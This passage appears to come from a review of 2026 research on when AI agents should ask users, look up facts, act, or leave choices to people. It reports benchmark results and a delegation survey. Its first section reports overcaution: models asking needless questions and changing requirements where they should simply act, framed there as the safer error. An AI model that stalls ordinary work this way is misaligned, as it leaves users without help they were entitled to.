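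In one example, four residents are choosing among four apartments, and they take the one whose worst ranking from any of them is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it last. In one task, the model doesn't know whether a resident prefers apartment 1 or 3. Neither would be that resident's last choice, so the model should pick apartment 1 without asking. In the matching task, the model doesn't know whether the same resident prefers apartment 1 or 2, and the less preferred one is that resident's last choice. The group should take the one the resident prefers, so the model has to ask.

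The researchers compared four models on 4,320 of the benchmark's tasks, which come in pairs like this one. A program computed the right decision for each task. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of tasks and got both decisions right in 85.6% of pairs. The corresponding figures were 91.5% and 83.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 87.3% and 76.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 83.5% and 70.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

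Most mistakes by the first three models were needless questions or needless changes to the requirements. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have just acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, but less than 1% of the tasks that did need a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have just acted. When the stakes are high, these mistakes are safer than failing to ask or make a change when one is needed.

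How the models had to answer also changed what they decided. On 2,160 tasks, three models answered under the original instructions, with the answer format spelled out, and with an added request for evidence. The evidence could be a list of the best action under each possible preference. Their shares of correct decisions were as follows:

| Model | Original instructions | Format spelled out | Format and evidence |
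|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |

A travel-booking agent could use the same method. Before the agent asks a question, its model would list the flight it would book under each plausible answer. If every answer leads to the same flight, the agent can skip the question.

The benchmark requires the agent to ask whenever no option is acceptable under all the possible preferences, however small the difference between the options. It doesn't account for probabilities or the burden of interrupting the user, so an agent that weighs the value of a question would sometimes be right to act where the benchmark marks it wrong.

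### Finding the facts that change a decision

The tasks in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* state exactly what is missing, but in ordinary work an agent has to discover that. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this with a new benchmark, Ask2Decide, which has 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. An operator knows facts that the agent's records lack, and the agent has to find them by asking.

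The benchmark measures how much a fact matters by its regret:

regret = smallest over plans of max( loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true )

Suppose the hidden fact is that a traveller must be home by six. An evening flight is perfect if the fact is false (a loss of 0) and useless if it is true (a loss of 1). An afternoon flight costs a little more, so its loss is 0.1 if the fact is false and 0 if it is true. The afternoon flight is the safest choice because its largest possible loss is only 0.1, and this is the regret. Unlike the value of deferring, regret depends only on the worst case, not on how likely the fact is.

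Many facts that change the best plan are paired with a similar fact that doesn't. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline affects the plan. An agent that reasons about its plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline more often than vehicle 2's, while an agent that asks about everything will learn both.

Four models played the agent, with a simulated operator. In the table, a loss of 0 means the best possible plan and 1 means a plan that can't work:

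| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't work | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

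GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from facts it failed to learn. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts, along with 39% of the irrelevant facts that resembled them. Asking more questions did not help because they were poorly chosen.

The test is harder than ordinary life because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Has anything else changed today?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher would probably answer it, and a traveller might volunteer that they have to be home by six. The rule isolates the agent's ability to work out what it needs to know, but it probably exaggerates how badly an agent would do with a cooperative user.

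Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary language model in the same role. The researchers used these sessions to make the simulated operator less forthcoming. Many of the tests described earlier rely on language models as users, so their agents may have recovered from mistakes more easily than they would with people.

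### Asking the user or checking the facts

When an agent lacks information, it can often look it up instead of asking the user, though the user can explain what they want. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 points in customer-service tasks where an agent lacked information. The missing information concerned the world, such as a booking record or an airline's rules, in 89.1% of cases, and the user in the other 10.9%. For example, if a traveller wants to move to a "later" flight, the agent has to ask what "later" means, but it should look up the ticket number itself.

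Their system, PROUR, uses two kinds of disagreement to decide where to look. It generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation. With p standing for these probabilities under one interpretation, it calculates

doubt about the user = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

doubt about the world = average of H(p)

The first line is the information-gain formula, with interpretations in place of utilities. Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean later today or later this week, and each meaning points clearly to a different flight. The doubt about the user is then one bit and the doubt about the world is zero, so PROUR asks the user. If both meanings point to the same flight, but there is a 50% chance that the fare rules forbid the change, the doubt about the user is zero and the doubt about the world is one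 bit, so PROUR checks the rules. When both are high, it asks the user first, because the answer may change what it needs to look up.

On τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks, PROUR raised the success rate of a Qwen3-8B agent from 17.4% to 28.2%, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method. It also needed 21 steps instead of 29. A version that could only ask the user succeeded on 25.2% of tasks, and one that could only check facts on 22.9%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%.

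Routing, or choosing whom to ask, accounts for only part of the gain. PROUR also includes a small model trained to write useful questions. The same system reached 22.5% before that training, so the training added about as much as routing did. The method doesn't weigh a question's value against the burden of asking it. If every interpretation it generates omits a preference, such as a wish to see a friend near the layover, PROUR won't detect any uncertainty about that preference.

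### Acting on preferences that may have changed

Old preferences create another problem, because an agent may not realise that it is missing information. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she now enjoys something sweet. An assistant should act on the preference when it is first established, ask or hedge when the mention of bakeries makes it uncertain, and update its behaviour when the user revises it.

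The researchers first asked people which replies they preferred in 500 conversations. They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on simulated conversations in five languages. The models either wrote their own reply or picked one of four, two of which were suitable:

| The preference is | People who preferred a reply that acts on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it | Suitable replies when writing | Suitable replies when picking |
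|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 59% | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% | 48% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 did best when writing replies, with 62% suitable for uncertain preferences and 68% for revised ones. The scoring counts only the main strategy in each reply, so a model that acts on the old preference and adds a question at the end may still fail. This scoring is strict for a conversation about food, but reasonable for an agent that buys a ticket before the user answers.

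These models acted too readily, whereas those in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* asked too much. The difference in tasks probably explains this better than the difference in models. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* points out the gap and lists asking as a possible response, while an ordinary conversation gives no sign that a preference has become doubtful. The large improvement when models could pick from a list supports this explanation, although a random pick would be right half the time.

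Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Giving the models an accurate history of the user's preferences had almost no effect, and other instructions mostly made them more cautious everywhere, including when the preference was settled. But when told which strategy to use, the models followed it in 95% of replies, so their difficulty lies in choosing the strategy. This is another argument for a separate preference learner, which could detect that a preference is old or contradicted and instruct the language model to ask.

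Training can also help. Dey and colleagues could usually tell from the activations of four smaller models whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, but they found little sign that the models used this information when choosing a reply. Ordinary training raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of strategy to people's preferences raised it to 65.5%. Other language models played the users and judged the replies, so we don't yet know how much real users would notice.

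### Decisions people want to keep

People may want to make some decisions themselves even when an agent knows enough to act, a possibility that all of these tests leave out. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than mental health, physical health and professional work.

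People wanted the agent to do more of the task if they trusted it more or expected it to save them money, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy did not predict how much people would delegate once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These are correlations from hypothetical scenarios that averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, so the survey can't show which travel decisions people most want to make themselves.

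The researchers also asked people who were open to some automation how the agent should do the task. Of the usable answers, 66% described help or collaboration and 48% described the agent carrying out the task, with some counted as both. Only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the agent's work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the agent to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. The answers show more clearly that people want to stay involved than that they want the final say, although people may not think to mention a right they take for granted.

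A rule based only on uncertainty can't represent this wish. If the agent is certain which hotel a couple would choose for their anniversary, the value of deferring is zero and the agent books it. But the couple may enjoy choosing, or feel that the trip means more if they planned it. The agent could include this in its decision by deferring when

value of deferring + value of making the choice > interruption cost

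If choosing the hotel themselves is worth £20 to the couple and the interruption costs them £10, the agent should show them the options even though it can already predict their choice. For a routine work trip, the value of choosing may be zero, or negative if the user finds it tedious.

An agent can't tell from people's hotel choices how much they value choosing for themselves. Ou's gateway wouldn't learn this reliably either, since a refusal could mean that the hotel is wrong or that the user wants to pick one personally. The simplest solution is for the agent to ask once, for each kind of decision, whether the user wants to make it themselves. A user could tell the travel agent to book work flights without asking but to always show them holiday hotels. The agent would then use its uncertainty only for decisions the user is happy to delegate.
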